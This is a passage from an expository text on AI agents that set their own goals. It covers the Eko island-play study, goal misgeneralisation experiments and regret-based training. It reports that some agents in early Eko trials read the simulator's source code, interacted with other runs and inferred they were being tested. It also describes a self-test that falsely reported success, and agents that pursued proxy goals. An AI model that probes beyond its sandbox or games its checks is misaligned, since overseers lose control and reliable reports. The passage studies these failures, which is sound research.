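In *Growing An Embodied Generative Cognitive Agent*, Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus (2023) propose giving language models embodied goals so that people will trust them more. They argue that people distrust these models partly because the models don't share the goals people use them for. For the sake of argument, they adopt the position that all goals, even those of mathematics, are refinements of the goal of keeping the body in working order. They report no experiments that test whether embodied goals would increase trust. A robot that looked after its own body would have goals of the same form as a person's, but they would concern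 its own battery and motors. These goals could conflict with what people wanted, for example if the robot and a person both needed the only free socket in a building.

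## Eko, a language model given a body and no task

Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus proposed giving language models goals about a body. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from a team at MIT, describes thirteen runs in which an AI coding assistant controlled a simulated creature on an island for thirty hours, with no task and no score. Most of the agents described so far began with very little knowledge of their worlds, but this agent, called Eko, begins with a language model's knowledge of physics, programming and human pastimes. That knowledge makes Eko far more capable, but also makes it harder to work out where its goals come from.

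### The island and the instructions

Eko's body can move to a position, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw an object. The project's web page, also titled *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes the island as 110 metres in size. The island has twelve small cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the highest of which is named Spire. Eko receives a text listing the name, position, size and colour of every object, but no images. The designers also hid a rule in the physics that makes new cubes appear when the rock lands hard enough.

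Every hour, a supervising program wipes the conversation and puts the objects back where they started, but it keeps Eko's files. One file is a log of past events, and another holds knowledge and techniques. Eko can also add notes and programs of its own. The language model's weights never change, so anything Eko learns has to be stored in these files.

Each session opens with the word "Begin". The model often ends its turn as if it had finished, and then receives an automatic reply, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Eko also has a character file that describes it as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning.

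The main runs used Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the company Anthropic. Cloos and colleagues compared it with several others.

| Model | Runs | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no curiosity file and a shorter prompt | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 |

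### What the agents did

Agent 9 reached the Spire in its second hour, after failing in its first. In hour 4 it spelled its name on the ground with 31 cubes, 19 of which it had made by throwing the rock. It then accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial to it. The ring came back with the next reset, and in later hours the agent mounted it on a ledge as a basketball hoop and set up ten cubes as bowling pins. It also "wore" the ring by placing it where the body reappears after a fall and then stepping off the edge of the island. From hour 15 on, it mostly laid patterns on the ground, including a sundial, a hexagram and several constellations.

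Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, one of them only in its final hour, and four built a tower of at least ten cubes. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. Almost every hour, it checked a list of the figures it had already made and drew a new one, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat. All thirteen agents began with the same island and the same files, so small accidents early on probably started these differences and the notes then preserved them. Some agents also did nothing for stretches of time, answering each automatic reply with a single full stop.

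The agents were given no test of success, but they sometimes set their own and failed them. In hour 22, agent 10 believed it had learned to juggle two cubes and tried for a record of fifty cycles. Its program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It had been grabbing each cube again just after letting go. It cancelled the record, lengthened the wait between throws and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. The agent was autotelic in the sense used earlier, but it also found a fault in its own test and replaced it.

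The researchers also had a standard, which became apparent when agents broke it. In early trials, some agents read the island's source code, or found other runs on the same computer and began interacting with them. Some worked out that they were subjects of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. A curious agent with no task has no obvious reason to avoid any of this, but Cloos and colleagues considered it a problem and restricted each agent to its island and its files.

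### Scoring play

Cloos and colleagues look for four signatures of play, which they take from writers such as the historian Johan Huizinga and the biologist Gordon Burghardt:

- *Self-imposed rules.* The agent adopts a restriction it does not need. Agent 1 hopped round a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground.
- *Recurrence with variation.* It returns to an activity in a changed form, as agent 12 did with its figures.
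- *Make-believe.* It treats a thing as something else. Agent 10 arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and at four o'clock went to stand as the hour hand.
- *Goals held lightly.* It pursues a goal for the sake of the activity, and may drop or change it.

Claude Opus 5, a language model, scored the runs. It read three at a time, one from each of the three Claude models, with the models' names removed. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on every signature, using examples of human play as a scale. For example, someone who must bounce a ball exactly three times before each shot at a target would score 50 for self-imposed rules. An agent's total for each signature is the sum of its episode scores. In the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 agents' totals were about five times those of Haiku 4.5 agents on each signature.

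The totals are sums, so an agent that does twice as many things gets twice the score even if none of them is more playful. The gap between the models may therefore reflect how much they did as well as how playfully they did it.

A separate count, also by a language model, found 495 episodes of play in the thirteen Opus runs (about 38 per run), 75 in the five GPT-5.5 runs (15 per run) and 112 in the five Kimi runs (about 22 per run). The count uses generous definitions. Any new goal that an agent gives itself can count under the first signature, so a much simpler program that picked its own target positions might qualify. Abandoning a goal can count under the fourth. In one episode, agent 1 set out to place a cube on the Spire, got stuck against the platforms three times and put the cube down somewhere lower. It may have done so because it held the goal lightly, or simply because it failed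 to reach the Spire.

The judge also comes from the same model family as the agents, and could favour the kinds of activity that Claude models tend to produce. To limit this bias, Cloos and colleagues told it that words alone never counted and that every episode needed visible action in the world. Parts of the record need no judge, since the simulator stored every position of every object. Those positions show that agent 10 placed twelve cubes in a circle and stood beside them, but calling that make-believe requires taking what the agent wrote while doing it at face value.

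The paper's claim is about behaviour and leaves open whether Eko enjoys anything. In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a Czech television report, Cloos went further and argued that Eko's play shares some underlying causal mechanisms with human and animal play. As evidence, Cloos said that the play made Eko more competent. A cognitive scientist at Berkeley found the work impressive but thought the paper did not establish that the models were really playing, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, a Ukrainian news report.

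### What thirty hours were worth

Cloos and colleagues measured competence by giving the thirteen Opus agents four goals they had never had before, with one hour for each goal. They compared these agents with thirteen new ones that ran on the same model but had empty notes.

| Goal | Agents with thirty hours of notes | Agents with empty notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
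| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar, but two agents managed only 4 cubes | Similar, and every agent beat 4 cubes |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

The notes account for much of the difference. Twelve cubes are enough for two towers of five, so an agent has to make more cubes by throwing the rock to build a third. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from agent 2's files, it built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Agent 1 had learned to throw while jumping. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire instead of one. But it got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

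These are convincing tests of whether the notes matter. They cover only three agents, which the researchers selected, and all five repeats of each test start from the same notes.

The throwing technique surprised the researchers as well. In the code for the island, the velocity of a thrown object is

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·b

Here s is the chosen speed, up to 10 metres per second, d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up, and b is the velocity of the body. If the body is standing still and throws the cube straight up at full speed, the cube leaves at 16 metres per second. If the body is rising at 10 metres per second, the cube leaves at 19.5 and climbs about 50% higher above the point of release.

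Agent 1 noticed the effect in hour 6, when a cube it threw during a jump reached a height of 32.2 instead of the roughly 26 it had predicted. It suspected that the cube had picked up speed from its body. A higher release point would also raise the peak, so to distinguish between the two explanations, it threw a cube while falling. The cube reached 16.3, lower than the 19.6 of a throw from standing, which the agent's downward speed could explain but the release height could not.

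Six of the thirteen agents made this discovery. Cloos and colleagues had not known the technique was possible, because GPT-5.5 had added the last term of the equation when it wrote the island's code from their description. The agents were less careful at other times. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, even though the island had no air.

It is less clear that play produced the advantage. The researchers compared thirty hours on the island with none, and an agent told to spend thirty hours mapping the island or practising building would also have had useful notes. Ramstad's version of Drescher's program learned most of what it could about its small world by acting at random. To credit play in particular, the researchers would need a comparison with agents that spent the same time doing something else.

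One new agent's run does give some support to exploring without a purpose. Its goal was to build as many five-cube towers as possible. It built two, declared this the maximum for twelve cubes, and went to look at things it had not tried. After carrying the rock around, it noticed a new cube. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and ended up with five towers.

### Notes as schemes

Cloos and colleagues quote Piaget on play but do not use his terms for learning, so this comparison is an interpretation. A technique in Eko's notes has the same three parts as one of Piaget's schemes, and Eko assimilates when it applies the technique to a new case. It also assimilates when it treats the ring as a basketball hoop, although that scheme came from human text rather than from anything Eko did on the island.

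Agent 9's climb of the Spire is the clearest case that resembles accommodation, because changing a belief gave the agent a new way to climb. The agent had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. In its second hour it came across this assumption and tried again, holding the rock higher, and the rock stayed where it was put. The agent carried the rock up to the platform beside the Spire, climbed on it and jumped, but fell short. It then added two cubes on top of the rock, jumped again and reached the top.

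Unlike Drescher's program and Georgeon's agents, which keep an old schema or sequence alongside the new one, Eko can rewrite the old note. But its designers instructed it, in the template for its knowledge file, to correct a disproved belief at once. They also instructed it to mark each claim as verified or as a hypothesis, and to write down what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, so some of Eko's scientific manner comes from following the template.

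The template could not help an agent whose mistake stopped it from collecting evidence. Agent 12 wrote that jumping lifted its body by about two centimetres, marked this as verified and advised its later self not to waste time on climbing. Other agents regularly jumped onto platforms. An agent that believes an action is useless stops trying it, so it never sees the evidence that might change its mind. Agent 12 kept its belief for the rest of its thirty hours and in the tests afterwards.

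Agent 7 had a similar problem. It believed that stacking cubes by placing them was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. It was among the weakest tower builders, even though it knew how to make extra cubes. When the researchers deleted the belief, its tallest tower grew significantly. The researchers could tell that both agents were wrong by checking their beliefs against the island, without any view on what the agents ought to be doing. But they noticed agent 7's mistake because the agent did badly at goals they had chosen.

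### How much the prompt supplied

Cloos and colleagues stress that nobody prompted Eko to generate tasks, experiment or play. The curiosity file comes close to such a prompt, since telling an agent that it loves exploring and bores easily strongly suggests how to spend its thirty hours.

The five runs without the curiosity file are the best evidence on this point. The researchers also cut the rest of the prompt in those runs down to where the files were and how to reach the island. By their analysis, the range of activities showed no clear difference. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the full curiosity file and did much less. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. So the file was apparently neither needed for variety nor enough to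 produce it. The choice of model seems to matter more, although each company's model ran inside that company's own coding assistant, with its own standard instructions.

This doesn't show that Opus 4.7 would do the same without prompting. The comparison records which activities from a fixed list appear in the agents' notes, not how much time the agents spent on them, and the paper gives no play scores for these five runs. The agents also still had the memory templates, with their prompts for hypotheses and techniques. Eko chose what to do, but the supervising program kept it active through the automatic reply and the hourly reset. Without the reply, the model would often have stopped. The researchers found that without the reset, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

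Earlier systems chose tasks in an explicit step. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the video game Minecraft, used a language model to propose a series of tasks, and stored the programs that worked to reuse them later. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files instead of a body. They instructed it to be curious and to propose its own task when the user had none for it.

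Their agent's behavior depended heavily on the prompt. It explored its folder only when encouraged to, and then often kept rereading the same files. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it might set itself the same task in the next run. It did best when instructed to record each task along with what it had done and the result. Eko needed less encouragement, perhaps because Opus 4.7 is a far stronger model, but an island with things to climb and throw also offers more obvious things to do than a folder of files.

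### Goals inherited from training

Nachkov and colleagues' agent was free to choose its own tasks, and those it proposed included a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter. These are standard programming exercises, and the researchers point out that they are common in such models' training data.

Eko's choices are more varied but look much the same in this respect. Basketball, bowling, hearts, Christmas trees, cathedrals and the constellation Orion all come from human culture, and an agent would not come up with Orion just by spending time on an island with twelve cubes. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain what Eko did, because it had never encountered this island and it learned things there that helped it later. This is a good argument about Eko's knowledge but a weaker one about its goals, because an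 agent can discover for itself how far a rock rolls and still have got the idea of bowling from people.

Some goals did come from events on the island. The attempt to throw cubes ever higher began with an unexplained measurement, and agent 10 adopted its stricter juggling test because the first one had gone wrong. But even these goals depend on the model already being inclined, before the run began, to explain surprises and care about records.

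Like other current models, Opus 4.7 was trained with reinforcement learning, so the agent may still act on habits that reward produced even though it receives none on the island. Cloos and colleagues specify that there was no *online* reward, and they do not try to explain where the behaviour comes from. Training may have played the same part here as the outer search in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Putting the same model on the island before and after reinforcement learning would be one way to find out how much that training contributes.

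Children also take most of their games from other people, and we still consider the games theirs, so inheritance alone doesn't disqualify Eko's goals. But it does make them hard to check. Georgeon's agents have a short table of valences that anyone can read, while Eko has no such table. Its preferences are somewhere in the weights of a model that another organisation trained for other purposes, and the main evidence about them is what Eko does and what it writes about itself. Agent 12 spent most of its thirty hours drawing pictures with cubes. It might have preferred drawing to climbing, or it might have settled for drawing because it believed it could not jump.

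## Goal misgeneralisation in the CoinRun and maze experiments

Like agent 12's drawings, good performance in training can have more than one explanation, even when researchers specify a goal. In experiments on goal misgeneralisation, researchers create this ambiguity on purpose, then move the agent to a place where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. These experiments also help to test whether an agent with no intended goal would avoid the problem.

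### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the tests it was in a random place, and the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, while still handling the obstacles well.

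Agents went for the coin far more reliably when 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Agents needed more variety in other tasks. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region around it during training.

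The researchers describe the CoinRun agent as having learned to "run to the end", but other descriptions are possible. The agent's network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each situation. The value estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them, which suggests a goal of reaching the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, so the two parts had learned different proxies.

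In another maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this counts as misgeneralisation only if the designer meant it to collect lines.

In a third environment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where gathering every key is a good plan. Later, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

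Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average over the paths τ that it takes there,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the system was pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability of the path if the system was following a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over many such rules. In a grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million times more likely under the first hypothesis. Another policy wandered at random until it met a memorised route, and its path was more likely under the second hypothesis. The comparison can thus distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has broken down. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does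 not formally specify what counts as low reward. A person has to choose both the reward and the threshold.

### When the reward is correct and visible

In the CoinRun experiment, the agent could not learn from its mistake because its training was over. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is more troubling because the agent could observe its own reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and in training an expert partner often showed it the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and was penalised repeatedly, doing much worse than if it had moved at random. Its training had rewarded only correct visits, and its observations included the penalties, but it had never needed to use them to decide whether to follow its partner.

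Another agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster was always an improvement, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and the forest recovered. In a version where trees could not grow back once they had all gone, the agent still cut them all down, and later learning could not bring them back.

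Misgeneralisation doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the model asked the user for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training but accept that designers can't anticipate every feature that happens to stay constant during training. An assistant trained before the Covid pandemic to book restaurant tables, for instance, would have had no examples of people who wanted to meet by video.

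### Training on the levels that expose a proxy

A designer may still get the wrong goal if the revealing situations are included in training but are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, while a perfect one averages 1. Training never finds an optimal policy, so if it stops within 0.02 of the best score, it may produce the mouse that always goes to the corner. Their first theorem shows that this can happen whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the training's margin of error. The theorem doesn't show that it will happen, because that depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

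Their remedy changes the training objective from average reward to regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. For a policy π in a level θ, this is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels Λ that makes the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent tries to minimise the result:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

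If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and the regret can be as high as 1. The mouse can reduce its regret only by learning to find the cheese. By the second theorem, a policy within 0.02 of the best value of this objective falls at most 0.02 short of the best possible return in any mixture of these levels.

Real adversaries are less capable than the one in the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. The simpler one stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them again. The other also makes small random changes to stored levels. The researchers compared these with ordinary training in three grid worlds and varied the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels were revealing in two of the worlds, and until about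 1 per cent were in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some did at lower shares.

The regret-based methods failed when revealing levels were so rare that the adversary hardly ever found one. They also had trouble estimating regret, because the best possible score for a level is usually unknown and they used the best score the agent had achieved there instead. In the keys-and-chests environment, the agent rarely did well on revealing levels even by luck, so its estimated regret was small, and the more elaborate adversary did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true best scores, the same adversary worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tested.

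All of this assumes that designers have a reliable reward for the intended goal in exactly the situations where the proxy fails, and they may not. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that learns to answer questions from human feedback. "Say what you believe" and "say what the checkers would mark as correct" lead to the same answers wherever the checkers are right. They lead to different answers on questions the checkers can't settle, where the checkers can't give reliable feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

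### How earlier training shapes later goals

Developmental accounts hold that what an agent learns first affects everything it learns afterwards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea with agents that learned one goal and then another. Each agent moved around small mazes looking for an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, trained in a single stage. Copies of these twelve then trained on a second object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

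To find out what the agents preferred, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first, if either. Each agent faced all 276 possible pairs, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained to seek, in 100 mazes per pair. Nothing in the training required the agents to behave sensibly in these mazes. The researchers then gave each object a single score per agent, similar to a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted 89.73 per cent of the choices they hadn't used to calculate the scores. (This figure leaves out near-ties and includes a further 190 agents, most of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.) The result shows that the agents' preferences were consistent, but it doesn't explain how training produced them.

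For that, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with about ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest version there is one number for each colour and shape, and the value v of an object is the sum of the numbers for its features. The chance that the agent goes to an object when it is the only one in the maze is

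P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The simulated training raises P, but a second term, with strength τ, rewards some randomness, so the object's value v stops rising at 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.7, so the limit is about 1.4, where P is about 0.8. Each stage of training moves the object's value to this limit and divides the change among the object's features.

Suppose that all the numbers start at zero and that both features of an object always receive equal shares.

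| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the new goal shares no features with the old one, so the values of blue and diamond do not change. In the third row, a red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Training has to add only another 0.7, and half of that goes to red, so the agent ends up valuing crosses half as much as it would have without the first stage.

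Brown and Young observed each of these effects in the real agents. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage. A feature shared by both goals grew stronger and limited the value of new features. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the result considerably.

The full method also includes a matrix S, which lets some features absorb more of the change than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Starting from zero with the fitted values, training on a red cross attaches about two thirds of the value to the shape and one third to the colour. Black has the weakest effect, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

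The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and takes only the training history as input. It predicted 87.71 per cent of the agents' preferences when "neither object" counted as a possible outcome, and 79.03 per cent when the researchers compared only the two objects. The second figure is the fairer comparison with the 89.73 per cent above. A version that left out the first stage of training did worse, at 77.28 and 71.69 per cent, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, at 87.10 and 78.58 per cent. Early goals persisted mostly because later training didn't remove them, not because they were learned first. Brown and Young used one type of network in one type of maze and trained each agent only once, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other systems.

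### Whether an agent without an intended goal can misgeneralise

All of these studies compare the agent's behaviour with what the designer wanted, which Langosco and colleagues call the intended objective and Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the true goal. Friedl and colleagues use the training objective. Someone who favours developmental agents could argue that an agent that is given no goal has none to misgeneralise. On this view, an agent that grew up among yellow lines and now collects yellow gems has simply developed a preference for yellow.

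Shah and colleagues distinguish three kinds of objective. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they write down, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. If the designer writes no task, only the design objective, in the usual sense, disappears. The agent still does something, and the people around it still have wishes about what it should do. The gap between its behaviour and their wishes remains, but the designer has lost a way to measure it.

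Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that either a badly specified goal or a misgeneralised one is enough to produce an agent that works against people. In both cases, the designer tries to give the agent a goal and fails. An agent could do the same damage if its designer never tried to give it a goal, even though it would have no intended goal to depart from.

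An agent of this kind can also fail by its own standard. Suppose one of Georgeon's agents learns to approach red things because they tasted sweet in its original environment. If it moves to an environment where red things are bitter, it will approach them competently and get something it dislikes. This has the same structure as running past the coin, with the agent's own valences in place of the designer's reward. This agent is better able to recover than the CoinRun agent was, because it still receives the valence and keeps learning from it. The agent that followed a bad partner could also observe its penalties, but it was no longer learning, so they did not change its policy.

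### An agent that likes sweet things

The case is harder when the agent's expectations are correct and the problem is its valence. Suppose an agent has a valence of 1 for the interaction "bite and taste sweet". Where it develops, every sweet thing is nourishing, and an observer scores each bite as +1. Its designer then moves it to a place where half the sweet things are toxic but taste exactly the same as the nourishing ones, and the observer scores each toxic bite as −1.

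| | Valence per bite | Average nourishment per bite |
|---|---|---|
| Where it develops | 1 | 1 |
| Where it is deployed | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 |

After a thousand bites in the new place, the agent has collected as much valence as it would have at home but gained no nourishment.

The name for this failure depends on what the designer wanted and what they rewarded. If the designer had rewarded nourishment and the agent had learned to pursue sweetness, it would be goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would now score badly on its training reward. If the designer wanted nourishment but gave the valence to sweetness, it is bad specification, because the agent scores perfectly on the numbers it was given. If the designer wanted nothing in particular, neither name applies. The agent eats the same things in all three cases. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison to evolution,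 which selected for offspring and produced animals that care about rich food.

Accommodation begins when a situation resists a scheme, but this agent meets no resistance. It sees something, bites it and tastes sweetness, as it expected. More variety in its early surroundings would not help either. Exceptions worked in CoinRun because the agent earned nothing when it ran past the coin, whereas putting toxic sweets in this agent's first home would give it more bites that each earn 1. Regret training fails for the same reason if the designer computes regret from valence, since an agent that bites everything sweet has zero regret. If the designer computes regret from nourishment instead, the agent's regret is 0.5 for each sweet thing it meets, because the best policy would eat only the nourishing half. But the designer can do that calculation only if somebody has already decided that nourishment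 is the goal.

A later interaction that the agent dislikes could still correct it, for example if a cramp follows each toxic bite and the designer gave cramps a negative valence.

| Valence of a cramp | Average valence of biting everything sweet | If toxic things look different | If they look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cramp | 1 | Bites everything | Bites everything |
| −1.5 | 0.25 | Learns to leave the toxic ones | Bites everything |
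| −3 | −0.5 | Learns to leave the toxic ones | Stops biting sweet things |

If the toxic kind looks different, the agent can form a new scheme for it, and the agent's nourishment rises to 1 per bite. Otherwise, the size of the penalty determines whether the agent keeps poisoning itself or gives up sweet food altogether, and the designer chose that size before anyone knew about the poison. The cramp also has to come soon enough for the agent to connect it with the bite. If it comes fifty interactions later, an agent that builds long sequences out of short ones may never connect the two.

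Some errors an agent cannot correct, however well it learns. If the first toxic bite is fatal, the agent cannot recover from it, just as the tree-chopper could not recover when its trees did not grow back. If the sweet things are a family's winter stores, the family goes hungry, but the agent would never encounter that hunger and its plans would keep working all winter.

Continued learning can sometimes correct a goal without any new reward. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the test levels, where it received no reward information, went back for a coin that a standard agent had passed. But it had learned from a reward for coins in training and could extend what it learned to the new levels. The sweet-eating agent has never had any signal that separates nourishment from taste.

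### Early preferences and later correction

Even when the agent feels the consequences, its history can delay the correction. Suppose an agent scores biting by adding up all the valence it has led to, roughly as Ernest does, and has a total of 1,000 from a thousand good bites. If cramps subtract 3 and the agent can't tell which things are toxic, each further bite lowers the total by 0.5 on average. The total then reaches zero only after another 2,000 bites, about 1,000 of them toxic. A lifetime average would reach zero at the same moment. An agent that gave more weight to recent experience would change sooner, but it would also forget useful things sooner.

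Brown and Young's results suggest that retraining could have a similar difficulty. In the simplified calculation above, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses values a red cross at 1.4 and a red diamond at 1.75. It has learned the new goal but would still choose the old one if it met both. The same could happen to an agent that first learns to seek round, sweet fruit and is later rewarded for sweet fruit with a safety label. Here sweetness corresponds to red, roundness to the diamond, and the label to the cross. Most of the value would go to sweetness, and the agent would end up preferring round, unlabelled fruit. The example shows how a correction can strengthen the preference it was meant to replace, although it extrapolates from a toy model of neural networks, and an agent built on valences would learn differently.

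Persistence would be welcome if the early preferences were good. If a designer could make an agent's first preferences harmless, there would be some reason to expect them to survive later training. But early environments tend to be simple, and many things that occur separately elsewhere occur together in a simple environment, as sweetness and nourishment once did.

Brown and Young's equations also suggest a way to weaken an old preference. If the diamond stays in the maze during the second stage but earns the agent no reward, each update that raises the value of the cross also lowers the value of the diamond. In the fruit example, the designer would leave unlabelled fruit within reach and reward the agent only for labelled fruit. But the designer would have to know which fruit was dangerous and write a reward that distinguished it, and an agent without a success criterion was supposed to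 make that work unnecessary.

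## Directing an agent that forms its own goals

Most people who build a robot want it to do something for them. If they give it drives and an environment instead of a task, they have to get what they want indirectly, by adjusting the drives, changing the environment or teaching the robot. Each requires some of the same work as writing a reward.

### Training instead of programming

The IDEAL Course, which teaches people to build agents like Georgeon's, concedes that a designer can hardly program such an agent for a predefined task and will have to train it, because none of the agent's data directly represents the state of the world. Suppose the office robot should take the post to desk 12. A conventional program has variables for the positions of the robot, the post and the desk, so the designer can write the task in terms of them. One of Georgeon's agents has only interactions, their valences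 and the sequences it has built from those interactions. After a month it may have a reliable way of getting to desk 12, such as "roll forward, touch a wall on the left, turn right", but another robot will have a different one, and the designer can't refer to either in advance.

The designer could instead define a new interaction, "let go of something and hear 'thank you'", give it a high valence, and ask the person at desk 12 to say thank you whenever the post arrives. The robot should then learn to deliver there. But there is still a test of success, which the person at desk 12 now applies. The interaction would have the same valence if a colleague at desk 3 said thank you for somebody else's letters. The course contrasts its agents with reinforcement learning robots whose experimenter may press a "reward button", but the spoken thank-you works much like that button.

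### Teaching an agent that sets its own goals

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They therefore want autotelic agents, which choose their own goals, to let a teacher influence the choice. The teacher could do this by changing how the agent represents goals or how it picks the next one to practise.

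Their model is guided play, in which a child explores and an adult steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. They found no counterpart in AI research at the time, where some agents learned entirely from a teacher's signals and others entirely alone. In the studies of children they draw on, free play works best before teaching, because the child then has interests that an adult can redirect. The adult gets the child interested in a particular goal, keeps the child working towards it and prevents frustration. The adult therefore has a success criterion from the start, even if the child doesn't yet share it.

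Sigaud and colleagues listed 19 properties of good teaching, covering the learner, the tutor and the exchange between them. IMAGINE, the agent that invents goals by recombining phrases, has five fully and three in a preliminary form. A later agent, GANGSTR, represents goals as spatial relations between objects and trains with a tutoring procedure called "Help Me Explore". With this procedure, GANGSTR has 11 properties fully and one in a preliminary form. It still can't learn by watching, recognise when somebody is trying to teach it, or work out why a teacher chose a particular signal.

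These gaps affect which goals the agent forms. In one study of 30 children building with blocks, none blindly copied the tutor's movements. They imitated only what they could already do fairly well, and used a demonstration as a hint about the next step. An agent without this ability has to take each signal literally. If someone says "good" when the robot picks up the post, it may learn that picking up post is the goal and never set off for desk 12.

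### When the caregiver leaves

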